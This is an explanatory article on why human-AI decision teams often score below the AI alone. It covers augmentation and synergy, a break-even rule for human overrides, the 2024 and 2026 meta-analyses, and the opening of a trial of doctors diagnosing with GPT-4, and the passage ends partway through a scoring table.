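# Human-AI teams that decide worse than the AI alone

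## What is compared when a person decides with an AI

People now make many decisions with advice from an AI system. A radiologist reads a chest X-ray alongside a program's estimate of disease, a judge sets bail with a computed risk score in the file, and a doctor consults a chatbot about a puzzling case before settling on a diagnosis. The pair is expected to do better than either would alone, because each can catch some of the other's mistakes. Experiments have mostly found a smaller benefit. A person with AI advice usually does better than a person without it, but often worse than the AI alone.

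For example, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, asked people to judge whether a hotel review came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent one. People working alone got 55% right. The AI's answers, which the experimenters had scripted, were right 73% of the time. People who saw those answers, with notes on the kinds of review where the AI often failed, got 69% right. They scored 14 percentage points higher than people working alone, but would have scored another four points higher by copying the AI every time.

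### Three conditions and two comparisons

Those three scores come from three conditions. In *person alone*, people answer without the AI. In *AI alone*, the AI's answers are scored without human changes, although a person may have written the prompt. In *person with AI*, people see the AI's output and then give their own final answer.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many experiments), defines two comparisons. *Augmentation* means that the person with the AI does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with the AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. With the hotel reviews, people with the AI scored 69%, which was augmentation because people alone scored 55%, but not synergy because the AI alone scored 73%. In another part of the same experiment, people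 identified birds from photographs. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%, which was both augmentation and synergy.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, call synergy "complementarity". Other writers use that word for any team that beats the AI alone, however well the person would have done unaided.

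The right comparison depends on the alternative to the team. Where law, ethics or safety rules out letting the AI decide, the realistic alternative is a person without AI, so augmentation is the right measure. Where the AI could decide by itself, a team without synergy is hard to justify on accuracy, because either the person or the AI alone would have done at least as well. Many studies report results only for the person alone and the person with AI, so they can show augmentation but not synergy, which also requires results for the AI alone.

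Vaccaro and colleagues also sort experiments by what people had to produce. A *decision task* asks for a choice among fixed options, such as real or fake, bail or detention. They also count a numerical estimate as a decision. A *creation task* asks for open-ended content, such as a text or an image. The distinction matters because the arithmetic below requires that a person either accept or reject the AI's answer. One can tell which happened with a diagnosis or a bail ruling, but mostly not with an essay that an AI drafted and a person half rewrote.

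### Four outcomes of reviewing advice

Suppose that a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. The advice is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes:

- *Correct acceptance*: the advice was right and the person accepted it.
- *Wrongful override*: the advice was right, the person rejected it and ended up wrong.
- *Missed error*: the advice was wrong and the person accepted it.
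- *Rescue*: the advice was wrong, the person rejected it and gave the right answer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), like much of the field, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. When there are only two options, a person who rejects wrong advice automatically gets the right answer. With ten species of bird to choose from, a person can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one, which leaves the score unchanged.

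*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a full set of numbers. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high while the screen showed a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had determined the correct answers, and the experimenters chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly three in four. The outcomes across all trials were as follows.

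| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice right (75% of trials) | Correct acceptance: 54.2% | Wrongful override: 20.8% |
| AI advice wrong (25% of trials) | Missed error: 15.3% | Rescue: 9.7% |

People ended up right in 54.2% + 9.7%, or about 64% of trials. The model by itself would have had 75%. They did catch a good number of its mistakes, nearly four in ten, but they threw away more than twice as many correct answers as they repaired wrong ones. (The experiment had no group working without the AI, so it cannot show whether there was augmentation.)

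The four labels record how a case turned out, not whether the person reasoned well. Fok and Weld make this point in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Two cases may look the same to the person deciding, but if the AI is right on one and wrong on the other, a label based on outcomes treats accepting the advice as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second. They prefer to call acceptance appropriate whenever the AI could be expected to do better than the person. By that standard, the person is not at fault for many missed errors. Psychologists and economists have separate terms for faulty weighing, automation neglect (giving the AI's information too little weight) and automation bias (giving it too much), and neither can be identified from a single outcome.

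### The break-even rule

The four outcomes lead to a simple condition for when a human reviewer improves on the AI. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. Let *w* be the share of its correct answers that the person wrongly overrides, and *r* the share of its errors that the person rescues. A fraction *a* of all cases starts out right, and of these the fraction 1 − *w* stays right. The remaining 1 − *a* of cases start out wrong, and the person repairs the fraction *r* of them. So

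team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

The AI alone scores *a*. Subtracting that leaves a gain of (1 − *a*)*r* − *aw*, which is positive only if

*r*/*w* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

An AI that is right 90% of the time gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. A person who overrides 5% of the correct answers loses 45 of them, and must correct 45 of the AI's 100 errors to match its accuracy. With 30 corrections the team finishes at 88.5%, below the AI, and with 60 it finishes at 91.5%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove that the team beats the AI only if corrected errors outnumber wrongful overrides.

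The required ratio climbs steeply as the AI improves.

| AI accuracy | Right / wrong per 1,000 cases | Ratio *r*/*w* needed | Rescues needed if the person overrides 5% of correct answers | Largest *w* at which break-even is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 730 / 270 | 2.7 | about 37 of 270 | 37% |
| 0.90 | 900 / 100 | 9 | 45 of 100 | 11% |
| 0.92 | 920 / 80 | 11.5 | 46 of 80 | 8.7% |
| 0.99 | 990 / 10 | 99 | about 50, of only 10 | 1% |

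As the AI's accuracy rises down the table, the number of correct answers lost to a 5% override rate grows only from about 37 to about 50, but the number of AI errors the person could correct falls from 270 to 10. At 99% accuracy, a reviewer who wrongly overrides slightly more than one correct answer in a hundred cannot break even, even by catching every error the AI makes. A more accurate AI is therefore harder for a person to improve on, even if the person is as good at spotting errors as before.

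Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit from the acceptance rate alone. If an AI is 90% accurate, a person who accepts less than 80% of its answers can never beat it. In 1,000 cases, that person rejects more than 200 answers, but only 100 of the AI's answers are wrong, so most of the rejections replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The rule can also be read in terms of evidence. The quantity *a*/(1 − *a*) is the odds that the AI is right before anyone checks, which are 9 to 1 for an AI with 90% accuracy. The ratio *r*/*w* is how many times more often the person overrides the AI when it is wrong than when it is right, so it measures how strongly the person's disagreement indicates an error. Overriding improves accuracy on average only when *r*/*w* is greater than the odds that the AI is right.

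A reviewer who cannot tell good advice from bad overrides both at the same rate, so *r*/*w* is 1. If the AI is right more than half the time, this reviewer will do worse than the AI on average, and can only tie with it by accepting everything. A short test may not show this, because of luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI gets seven of ten questions right, a person who accepts seven of its answers at random and overrides the other three still has an 18% chance of outscoring it.

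A skilled person can still make the team less accurate than the AI alone. For example, a person might be right 80% of the time on a two-option task, make mistakes unrelated to the AI's, and always go with their own view. If the AI is 90% accurate, this person overrides 20% of its correct answers and corrects 80% of its errors. The second rate is 4 times the first, but it would have to be 9 times the first for the team to match the AI. The team scores 80%, the person's own accuracy, because they have in effect ignored the advice. Someone less accurate than the AI can still add to it, but only by overriding it selectively, in cases where they have unusually good grounds, for instance because they know something about the patient that the AI was never given.

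In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, people overrode about 28% of the AI's correct verdicts and corrected about 39% of its wrong ones. The second rate was 1.4 times the first, but it would have had to be 3 times as high for people to match the AI's own accuracy of 75%. One group saw only the verdict, while another also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group did better because it accepted more advice, both right and wrong, and not because it was better at spotting errors. It overrode 23% of correct verdicts instead of 32%, and corrected 35% of wrong ones instead of 44%. When an AI is right 75% of the time, accepting more of its advice indiscriminately raises accuracy, and accepting all of it would have raised accuracy to 75%. An improvement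 in the team's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people have learned to judge the advice.

### Limits of the rule

The rule is about whether the team beats the AI, which counts as synergy only when the AI does better than people alone. In the bird task, people alone scored 81%, so a team that scored 78% would have beaten the AI but done worse than people without it.

It also counts every error as equally serious, which is false in many of the settings where people most want a human reviewer. Vaccaro and colleagues give radiology and bail as examples where a rare error may do extreme harm, and there it may be worth keeping a person who lowers average accuracy but prevents the worst mistakes. If each error that the person rescues would have done three times as much harm as each error that the person introduces, then in the example of 1,000 cases 15 rescues offset the 45 wrongful overrides,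 and the required ratio falls from 9 to 3. The harder part is agreeing on how much harm each error does. This adjustment doesn't help a reviewer who mostly rescues the AI from minor errors.

The derivation also assumes that the person sees the advice and decides last, as in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. It does not cover delegation, where a rule sends some cases to the AI and others to the person, and nobody reviews the AI's answers. In some experiments, people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Their final answers can be counted in the same way, but sticking to one's first answer may be a different habit from overriding advice that was on the screen from the start, so the rates *w* and *r* from one design may not apply to the other.

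*w* and *r* are also not fixed traits of a person. Schoeffer and colleagues cite work in which people relied too much on highly capable AI and too little on weaker AI. With a better AI, people may therefore make fewer wrongful overrides but also fewer rescues, which moves the team's score closer to the AI's own but not above it.

Ferrario and colleagues raise objections that apply to any comparison of scores. Nobody can compute *a*, *w* or *r* until the correct answers are known, so the comparison describes past cases and does not show a doctor or judge what to do in the current one. It is also purely relative, so a bad AI and an unskilled person can show synergy by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. And it leaves out both the size of the gain and the time the person spent to get it, so a gain of a tenth of a point counts as a success even if it took an hour of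 deliberation.

### Hedges' g and confidence intervals

Experiments on people and AI measure success in different units, such as the percentage of correct answers, the error in a price estimate or the minutes taken. To compare or pool the results, researchers convert each one into a standardized difference. They subtract one group's average score from the other's and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. *Hedges' g* is this number with a small correction, because standardized differences are too large on average when groups are small. *Current Research and Statistical Practices in Sport Science* gives one form of the correction, which multiplies the standardized difference by 1 − 3/(4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the groups.

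Suppose 20 people with an AI average 75% on a test, 20 people without it average 70%, and scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing the 5-point gap by the standard deviation gives 0.5, and the correction brings *g* to 0.49. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a person in the middle of the first group would outscore about seven in ten of the second. By convention, a *g* around 0.2 is small, around 0.5 medium and around 0.8 large. Because *g* measures the gap relative to the spread of scores, not in percentage points, the same 5-point gap would give a *g* of about 1 if the standard deviation were 5 points.

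The baseline for augmentation is the person alone, and the baseline for synergy is whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. A positive *g* means that the team did better than the baseline, and a negative *g* means that it did worse. One experiment can therefore have a positive *g* for augmentation and a negative *g* for synergy.

Any such figure comes from a limited number of people and would have been somewhat different with others. A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that shows this uncertainty, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In the hotel-review task, the gain of 14 points over people working alone had an interval from 6 to 22 points. When the interval for a difference excludes zero, researchers call the result statistically significant. When it includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect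 but do not show that there is none. In the invented test above, with 20 people in each group, the interval around 0.49 runs from roughly −0.14 to 1.12, which covers everything from a slight harm to a very large benefit. With 200 people in each group, it would run from about 0.3 to 0.7.

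## The meta-analyses of human-AI experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments to find out how common it is for people to fall short of an AI, as one group did in the hotel-review task. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in October 2024. Two years later they completed a second meta-analysis, limited to generative AI, in which AI agents did almost all of the searching and coding. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

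### How the 2024 meta-analysis worked

The researchers searched three databases for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 whose abstracts mentioned people, AI, some form of help or collaboration, and an experiment. They also followed citations to and from the papers that qualified. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers.

A paper qualified only if it reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the person with the AI. This excluded every study that compared only people with and without AI. A paper also had to give the number of participants and the spread of their scores, or enough information to work these out. Where a paper showed its results only in a chart, the meta-analysts asked the paper's writers for the numbers and, if they got no answer, used software to read the values off the chart.

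The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, each a Hedges' g that compares one team with its baseline. An experiment yields several effect sizes if it tests several kinds of advice or scores people in several ways, and these are not independent. For example, if an experiment compares four kinds of explanation with a single group working alone, and that group happens to be unusually weak, all four teams will look good by comparison. Treating the four results as separate findings would count the same chance error four times.

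Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a *three-level model*. It divides the variation among effect sizes into chance differences between participants, real differences between the conditions of one experiment, and real differences between experiments. Ten effect sizes from one experiment carry much less weight in this model than ten from separate experiments. The model allows the true effect to vary between experiments, so its result is an average of effects that may differ widely.

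### Results of the 2024 meta-analysis

On average, the teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy. They did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74), which is called augmentation. By convention, the loss is small and the gain is medium to large.

The paper's supplement also compares the teams with the AI alone. On average the teams did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. They could beat the AI on average and still do worse than the better of the person and the AI, because the AI was not always the better one. In 121 of the 370 comparisons, people alone beat the AI, and the teams beat it by a very large margin (2.20). In the other 249, the AI was stronger, and the teams did worse than it by 0.53. The finding that teams do worse than the AI alone therefore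 applies to the two-thirds of comparisons in which the AI was stronger than the person.

| Comparisons | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval | Augmentation (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | 0.64 |
| AI stronger alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 | 0.74 |
| Person stronger alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 | 0.65 |
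| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 | 0.52 |
| AI explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 | 0.62 |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 | 0.65 |
| AI confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 | 0.59 |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 | 0.66 |
| Work divided in advance | 4 | +0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 | 0.16 |

The table's most reliable contrast is between cases where the AI was stronger and cases where the person was stronger. When the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone but gained the most over people alone, because a strong AI raises a weaker person's score while that person lowers the AI's. Most of the *moderators* (features of an experiment that may go with larger or smaller effects) were registered in advance, but this one was not, so the finding is exploratory.

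Teams showed a loss on decision tasks and a gain on creation tasks. The gain is not significant by itself, since it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task is significant. The paper suggests that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well. A simpler explanation is that creation tasks may have favoured teams because people were still better than AI at them between 2020 and 2023. In the paper's supplement, teams beat people by an effect size of 0.52 and the AI by 1.07 on creation tasks, so the AI was generally the weaker of the two. The analysis tested each moderator separately, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

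Much research in those years tried to improve teams by showing people why the AI gave its answer or how confident it was. Neither made a significant difference, nor did the type of participant, such as expert or novice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), a large experiment in the dataset by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested 1,626 people on three tasks. The teams beat both the people and the AI working alone in every condition, but here too explanations added nothing significant to a display of the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues noted that the earlier studies in which explanations improved teams had all used an AI far more accurate than the person, so accepting more advice alone would have raised scores.

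Since the person almost always decided last, the data contain little about other arrangements. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. In one, physical therapists gave corrections to an AI that then assessed the patient, and accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, people edited summaries that an AI had written. The edited summaries averaged 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves. In the third, a model kept some images and delegated others to a person.

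Synergy also varied with the type of AI, the data and the year of publication. It was lowest on purely numerical data (−1.08) and close to zero on images (+0.07). It was −0.59 with simple statistical models but almost zero with deep learning (−0.02). It rose from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to +0.01 in 2022 and +0.11 in 2023, which the paper interprets as a possible sign of slow progress. Newer experiments may well use deep learning more often, so it is hard to say which of these features matters.

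The average does not depend on a few unusual studies. Leaving out any single effect size, experiment or paper gives an average between −0.28 and −0.19. Removing 11 outliers gives −0.25, and removing all the values that had to be estimated gives −0.21.

### One design, three tasks

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it, and that people who are worse at the task are worse at this too. This would explain why it matters so much whether the person or the AI is stronger. Malone repeats the idea in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. Their example is the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that produced the hotel-review and bird figures. The paper on that experiment supports the idea less well than the example suggests.

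Cabrera and colleagues gave each of 225 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, 30 items from one of three tasks. The tasks were the reviews, the birds, and sorting satellite photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as meadow or glacier. The experimenters scripted the AI to be right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, two of five items from one difficult group and one of five from another. Its accuracy was therefore 22 of 30, or 73%, but they told participants it was 90%. One set of participants had no AI, a second saw its answers, and a third saw its answers and, on the ten difficult items, a note giving the AI's accuracy on items of that kind.

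| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI answers and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | no significant change |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who saw the AI's answers without the notes did not do significantly better overall than people alone on any of the three tasks.

People were better than the AI on the bird task, so by the hypothesis they should have known when to ignore it. But in one of the difficult groups, which contained two similar woodpeckers, the AI was right only one time in five. People without AI told the two apart fairly well, while people who saw the AI's answers did significantly worse because they accepted its mistakes. The notes corrected this, so the synergy on the bird task depended on telling people where the AI was weak, even though they were better than it.

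The satellite task should have produced the largest gain, since people there were furthest ahead of the AI, but it produced no significant gain. Vaccaro and colleagues mention this task in their example without giving its result. It does fit their hypothesis in one respect, because according to Cabrera and colleagues, people with only the AI's answers noticed and corrected its errors unprompted, and at 90% they had little room left to improve.

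The hypothesis fits the hotel reviews best. The difficult groups there were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The AI was right on only one in five of these, and because a review is either real or fake, someone who knew this could give the opposite answer and be right on four in five. A person who copied the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the difficult ones would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. People given notes on when to trust the AI got 69%. The notes helped them on the ordinary reviews, where the AI was nearly always right, but not significantly on the difficult ones. These people were weak judges of reviews and also made poor use of the notes. Still, this is one task, with about 25 people in each condition.

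The pattern in the meta-analysis could also arise even if people were equally good at telling when to trust the AI. For example, two people might each keep their own answer on the half of the cases where they feel surest and take the AI's answer on the rest. The AI is right 73% of the time on both halves. The stronger person is right on 91% of the surer cases and 71% of the others, or 81% overall. The weaker person is right on 65% and 45%, or 55% overall. Both are 20 points more accurate on the surer half, so they know their own limits equally well. With the AI, the stronger person scores 82%, slightly better than either the person or the AI alone. The weaker person scores 69%, four points below the AI alone, because even their surest answers are less reliable than the AI's.

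*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) analyses seven clinical case studies and proposes another mechanism, a "dominance trap" in which people correct an AI less when it is much stronger than they are, so its remaining errors go through. People in this trap might recognise some of the errors but no longer intervene.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled only experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. Its name refers to AI agents that repeat the whole review on a schedule and add new studies as they appear. The results below are from October 26, 2026.

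The search began with databases and the studies listed in twelve earlier reviews. The system then followed citations in both directions from every paper that qualified, which produced 15,495 records. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another, running on GPT-6 Astra, read the full papers, kept 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes. Unlike in the 2024 meta-analysis, papers did not have to report how the AI scored on its own. They had to be peer-reviewed, so many of the experiments probably tested models that are now well behind the newest.

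People with generative AI outperformed people alone by an effect size of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), close to the 0.64 found in 2024. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, also came with a score for the AI alone. In these, the teams did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). This replicates the 2024 result on an almost entirely different set of studies, and the apparent improvement of 2022 and 2023 did not carry over to the newer set. The loss was larger than the 0.23 found in 2024, as the break-even rule would predict for stronger AI, but the two intervals overlap and the difference may be chance.

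Augmentation was again larger where the AI was stronger than the person. The AI outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while on creation tasks people and AI performed about equally well alone. Dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different subtasks, was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. Crowdworkers benefited less than other participants.

Experiments in which the AI explained itself showed more augmentation, a pattern that did not appear in the 2024 data. This need not mean that explanations help people judge advice, since in Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment they only led people to accept more of it. The meta-analysis reports the link for augmentation only. It tested many moderators without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats all of these associations as suggestions for future experiments.

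The reliability of these numbers depends partly on the agents. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent running on another company's model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, then checked its own sample of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

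These audits make it unlikely that the system is badly broken, but they cannot show that it is accurate. With 27 agreements in 30, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. With no errors found in 30 papers, the true error rate could still be as high as about one paper in ten. The audits are even weaker evidence about missed studies. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records. If it was wrong about 1% of them, some 130 papers would be missing, and a sample of 30 would probably not reveal this.

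The synergy estimate has been checked the least. Only about one experiment in eight had a score for the AI alone, so a random sample of 30 papers would contain about four such experiments. The reported extraction check covers averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, but not the labels for features such as division of labour, on which the moderator results depend. The authors also acknowledge that two AI models may agree because they make the same mistake.

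Tests of other AI tools give some reason for caution. Macnamara (2026), commenting on a test of eight language models that extracted data for meta-analyses, notes that accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* reports that AI tools catch 88% to 96% of eligible studies at screening but are less reliable at extraction, sometimes omitting outcomes or inventing numbers. Those tests almost certainly used older models than AutoAnalysis does. The strongest support for the 2026 estimates is that they resemble the 2024 estimates, which were based on data that people coded by hand.

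### Very different results in one average

Both meta-analyses combine experiments whose results differ widely. In the 2024 meta-analysis, an estimated 97.7% of the variation in synergy came from real differences between experiments and not from chance in who took part. That percentage, called *I*², partly reflects how precise the individual studies are, so the size of the differences is easier to interpret. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1 (a variance of 1.19), nearly five times the average loss of 0.23.

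If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero. The raw results are similar. In 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone. So the average loss of −0.23 predicts little about any particular team.

Knowing whether the human or the AI is stronger helps predict how a team will do, but less than one might hope. Among comparisons where the AI was stronger, the average loss was 0.53 and the standard deviation was again about 1.1. By the same calculation, roughly a third of those teams would still have done better than the AI. The supplement includes these separate breakdowns because a referee asked for them, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Results also vary widely in the 2026 analysis, with an *I*² of 93.8% for synergy. Excluding 8 outliers from its 54 experiments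 shrinks the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still significant.

### Is the baseline too high?

A more technical objection is that comparing a team with "the better of the two" tends to make the team look worse than it is. Both scores contain some luck, and the higher one tends to be the luckier one. Suppose the person and the AI are both truly right 70% of the time, and each measured score has a standard error of 3 points. The expected value of the higher score is then 70 + 3/√π, or about 71.7%. A team that is also truly right 70% of the time would appear, on average, to lose about 1.7 points.

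The bias shrinks as the true gap between the two grows. With a gap of 5 points and the same standard errors, the baseline is only about a quarter of a point too high. With a gap of 10 points the bias nearly disappears, because chance rarely changes which one scores higher.

The example corresponds to groups of 25 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so a bias of 1.7 points is a Hedges' g of 0.11. That is about half of the 2024 loss of 0.23, but the bias would be that large only if person and AI tied exactly in every experiment. With groups of 100, it would be half as large. The bias is also smaller when only one score is uncertain. Cabrera and colleagues fixed their AI's accuracy in advance, and if the AI's 70% in the example were exact, the bias would fall from 1.7 to 1.2 points.

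The bias therefore probably makes the average loss look somewhat larger than it is, and it matters most in experiments with small groups where people and AI perform about equally well. It cannot explain a loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger. It also cannot explain the gain of 0.46 where people were stronger, because it makes synergy harder to find.

Some experiments do find synergy. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with recommendations from a language model, which itself drew on a conventional optimisation program. These teams scored 0.534. The two baselines were people with only the program and the language model with the program. The better baseline scored 0.484, so the teams gained about 10%, a highly significant difference.

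The baseline may also be too low, or at least incomplete. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) discusses a different benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's and the AI's recommendations and chooses rationally between them. This score is an upper limit for the team. Comparing the team with the better of the person and the AI alone shows whether the team is worth having, but not how much of the available information it wasted. On the hotel reviews, a team needed 73% to match the AI, but could have reached 87% with the notes.

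An organisation has to measure its staff and its AI separately before it knows which one to compare the team with. In the MIT Sloan article, Vaccaro advises managers to run randomised tests of staff alone, AI alone and the two together before choosing one.

### Tasks without practice or context

The experiments may also understate what people could do with more experience. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed what participants in the 74 papers had a chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 items, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 papers included a condition with feedback. Without it, people have little chance to find out where the AI is unreliable.

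Synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider in studies where the AI explained its answers, with synergy of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. The finding that explanations make no difference may therefore come from averaging a benefit when people get feedback with harm when they don't. However, only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and the interval around their positive average includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned who got feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the result.

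An average over a session can hide learning, as it did in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment. On the hotel reviews, the accuracy of people with the notes improved by about 0.6 percentage points per item. If it rose in a straight line and averaged 69%, it would have started near 60% and ended near 78%, passing the AI's 73% at about the twenty-second item. The experiment was too small for us to be sure exactly how accuracy changed, but a longer session might have ended in synergy.

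Laboratory tasks also remove one of the main reasons for having a person in the team. Someone who identifies a bird from a photograph sees exactly what the AI sees, whereas a doctor or judge often has contextual information that the AI lacks, such as something a patient has just said. Berger and colleagues also cite Jessica Hullman and colleagues, who argue that many experiments do not give participants enough information for even a perfectly rational person to find the right answer. A failure to beat the AI then reflects the design of the task as much as human judgement.

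Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply to the tasks and participants that researchers happened to choose, which may not resemble real workplaces. They included only experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, which leaves out any task that a person or an AI cannot do alone. But artificial designs can also favour the human-AI team. Cabrera and colleagues concentrated the AI's mistakes in a few recognisable groups and made them far more common than the stated accuracy implied, which gave people more chances to correct the AI than they would usually have. Studies of professionals at work could test whether context and experience turn the losses into gains.

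### Results that never appeared in print

Meta-analyses can mislead if researchers publish mainly successes. A common check is whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, which would happen if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. The 2024 analysis found no significant sign of this for synergy. It did find one for augmentation, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone may be too high. The 2026 analysis also found a clear warning sign for augmentation and no significant one for synergy.

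According to the meta-analysis, a preference for publishing good news should produce too many reports of synergy, so it is unlikely to have caused an average loss. That is reasonable for synergy, but researchers who want to show the dangers of relying on AI also have an interest in publishing failures. The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. If researchers mostly study tasks at which AI already excels, losses will dominate the average even if every result is published.

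### What the referees disputed

The version first submitted to the journal was quite different. It covered 25 papers, measured success by a ratio of average scores, and included new experiments in which people wrote web pages with the language model GPT-3. One referee recommended dropping the new experiments, playing down the ratio, and looking for features associated with success. The authors did all three, so much of what the paper reports about moderators came from this advice.

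The same referee later objected to the term "weak synergy", which the authors had used for an improvement over the person alone. The referee argued that synergy implies a benefit to both sides, whereas here a strong AI helps a weaker person, much as a search engine or a word processor does. The authors renamed the category "human augmentation".

The most basic disagreement was about averages. Another referee argued that people supervise AI in radiology, bail decisions and software mainly to prevent rare and serious errors. An AI may easily win on average while an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% would still be unacceptable, and comparing average scores doesn't show whether the person prevents such errors. The revision made in reply added remarks about costly errors in radiology and bail but no analysis of rare errors, and the 2026 update has none either. The objection therefore stands for both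 meta-analyses, but it isn't evidence that human reviewers catch rare, serious errors, which would have to be measured separately.

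## Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial from late 2023 in which doctors who could consult GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored almost the same on difficult cases as doctors who could not. When the researchers put the same cases to GPT-4 themselves, it scored far higher than either group. The trial found little sign that doctors' training helps them use an AI's advice better than online workers judging hotel reviews do.

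### How the trial worked

All 50 doctors held US licences, and 44 were internists. The researchers recruited them through email lists at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attending physicians, who practise independently, and 24 were residents, who are still training in a specialty. The researchers randomly assigned 25 doctors to each group, balancing the numbers of attendings and residents.

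Both groups could use whatever they normally consult, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. One group also had a ChatGPT account running GPT-4, while the researchers told the other group not to use any language model. Each doctor had one hour for up to six cases, and the researchers asked them to prioritize the quality of their answers over finishing every case.

The cases came from a collection of 105 descriptions of real patients, which researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1990s. They have kept the collection unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have seen the cases in training. Four members of the study team chose six cases, avoiding easy ones and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give away the diagnosis. For example, "livedo reticularis", a term that suggests a short list of diseases, became a "purple, red, lacy rash".

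### What the grid rewarded

Goh and colleagues assessed the doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis, whereas many studies of diagnosis count only whether the final answer is right. The doctors filled in a grid in which they named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps, such as further tests. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from, and discussed any scores that differed by more than 10%.

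*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), which reused the cases and the grid, gives the maximum as 19 points. That total and the marking rules in the original paper together imply the following division of points.

| Part of the answer | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses, 1 point each | 3 |
| Findings that support each diagnosis, up to 2 points each | 6 |
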